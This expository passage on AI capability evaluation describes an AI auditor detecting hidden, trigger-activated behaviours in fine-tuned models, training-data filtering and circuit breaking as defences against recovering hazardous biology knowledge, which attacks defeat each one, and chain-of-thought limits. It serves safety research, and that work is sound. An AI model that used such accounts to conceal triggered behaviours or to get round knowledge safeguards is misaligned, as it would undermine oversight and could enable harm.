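Shone and Dunlap's comparison can also reveal a behaviour that stays dormant throughout testing. They gave an AI auditor 58 models with hidden behaviours, and it investigated each one three times with each of three sets of tools. According to 凤凰网, the auditor identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it could only read outputs, 61% when it could also push the model further in the direction that fine-tuning had taken it, and 75% when it had information about the neurons as well. One model would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, but the auditor identified the behaviour all three times when it had the neuron information.

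A mechanistic account can distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but suppresses it, even when the two behave identically. It does this best when the ability is present, because an intervention can restore the behaviour and show conclusively that the model has the ability. If researchers find no suppressed mechanism, they may have missed one. The comparison also requires the original model, which outsiders may not have.

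### Models that never saw the material

A model's training history can be better evidence that it lacks certain knowledge than a search of its weights. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to hazardous biology from a training set, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents. The strictest version removed 8% to 10% of documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

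The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions that came without a list of possible answers. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to a model trained on unfiltered data. This method trains a model to scramble its activations whenever it processes harmful text. Despite its name, it does not require anyone to identify a circuit. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

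That experiment is a good test for hidden knowledge because the Wikipedia text did not teach the filtered models any hazardous biology. It is therefore unlikely to have taught the other models any, so they had probably kept the knowledge all along.

The filtered models had a different weakness, because they kept their full ability to read a passage and answer questions about it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, unlike filtering, interfered with this reading ability. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a helpful passage in the prompt.

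| What may change | Knowledge shown after circuit breaking | Knowledge shown after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Little | Little |
| The prompt includes a passage with the answer | Little | Much |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Much | Little |
| Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant text | Much | Little |
| Fine-tuning on relevant text, and a passage in the prompt | Much | Much |
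| Full retraining on unfiltered text | Much | Much |

Which model's inability is stronger depends on the attack. Someone worried about users who supply documents would prefer circuit breaking, while someone publishing the weights would prefer filtering. Combining the two methods improved resistance to several kinds of attack.

The resistance to fine-tuning might not hold against a longer or better-designed attack. The researchers made only four attacks, each taking around 17 hours on two processors, and the 300 million tokens amount to about 0.05% of the models' original training data. A model with the same architecture did learn the material when its training data included it.

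A causal history usually explains past events, but here it supports a claim about what could not easily happen. The models cannot recall particular findings that they never read about and could not have worked out. This reasoning depends on the filter, because any documents it missed might have taught the models some of the facts. So the researchers chose to remove too much.

### Writing out the steps

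Extra computation can overcome an inability without changing the weights. A transformer's single pass is limited to TC0, but this limit does not apply when the model writes intermediate steps, because each new pass can read what the earlier ones wrote.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a model must work out where it ends up after a long list of swaps. Most theorists believe that a log-precision transformer cannot do this for arbitrarily long lists in one pass, though nobody has proved it. The task becomes easy if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap. If the ball starts under cup 1 and the swaps are 1 with 2, 2 with 5, and 3 with 4, the model writes 2, 5 and 5. Each pass only has to find the latest position and apply the next swap.

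According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the gain from such steps depends on how many the model may write. If the number can grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

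A single pass takes polynomial time, so a polynomial number of passes does too. A transformer limited to that many passes therefore cannot solve any problem outside P. It can solve every problem in P because it can imitate a simple computer by writing down one step of the computer's work at a time, and a simple computer can solve any such problem in a polynomial number of steps.

The theorem allows different weights for each problem, so it doesn't show that a particular trained model can solve everything in P. A trained model also makes mistakes. If it handles each swap correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it completes 100 swaps without a mistake 37% of the time, but 1,000 swaps only 0.004% of the time. At 99.9% per swap, these figures rise to 90% and 37%. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore let a model often complete a long task that it almost never completed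 before.

Repeated attempts can have a similar effect when there is a way to check the answers, such as a test suite for a program. A model that succeeds on 1% of independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300. If having an ability means succeeding within a fixed budget, the same weights may lack the ability at one budget and have it at another.

### Circuits in long runs

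A circuit for a single pass explains how an output token depends on the text before it. In a long run, each step adds the next token, and anything a tool returns, to the end of that text. Suppose researchers have proved that the model never ranks token X first on any text in a set S. The proof covers the whole run only if the text is in S at every step, from the prompt onward.

The proof about token 4 in the toy model meets this condition because S includes every possible text, so token 4 never ranks first, however many steps the model takes. A result about sentences with two names does not meet it, because the run leaves S as soon as the model changes subject. If the software samples from the full distribution, any token might come next, so S would have to include every possible continuation.

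A complete account of each forward pass may reveal little about what a model can achieve over many passes. Consider a model that can add two digits and a carry, write down the result and move one place to the left. Its circuits deal with single digits, but by repeating these steps it can add numbers hundreds of digits long. The model reads its earlier partial results from the text it has written, so no connection inside the network links the first step to the last. To work out what the model could do, researchers would have to analyse the whole procedure, including what the model writes down and when it stops.

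Tools go further, because they add abilities that the weights do not contain. With a calculator, a model only needs to write the problem and copy the result. The circuits that produce the request do not explain how the calculator works or limit what it can return.

Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt and the surrounding software as conditions in which a model operates. Once the software becomes especially complex, they think it is better to regard the whole arrangement as a new model, though they consider the boundary largely a matter of convention. For someone trying to prevent harm, it makes no difference whether the ability belongs to the model or to the model with its tools. A filter that caught every harmful output would make a product safe even though the model inside it kept its abilities, and a model could use a search engine to find biology that had been filtered out of its training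 data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that in such cases people could use the search engine themselves, so the model would probably give them little extra help.
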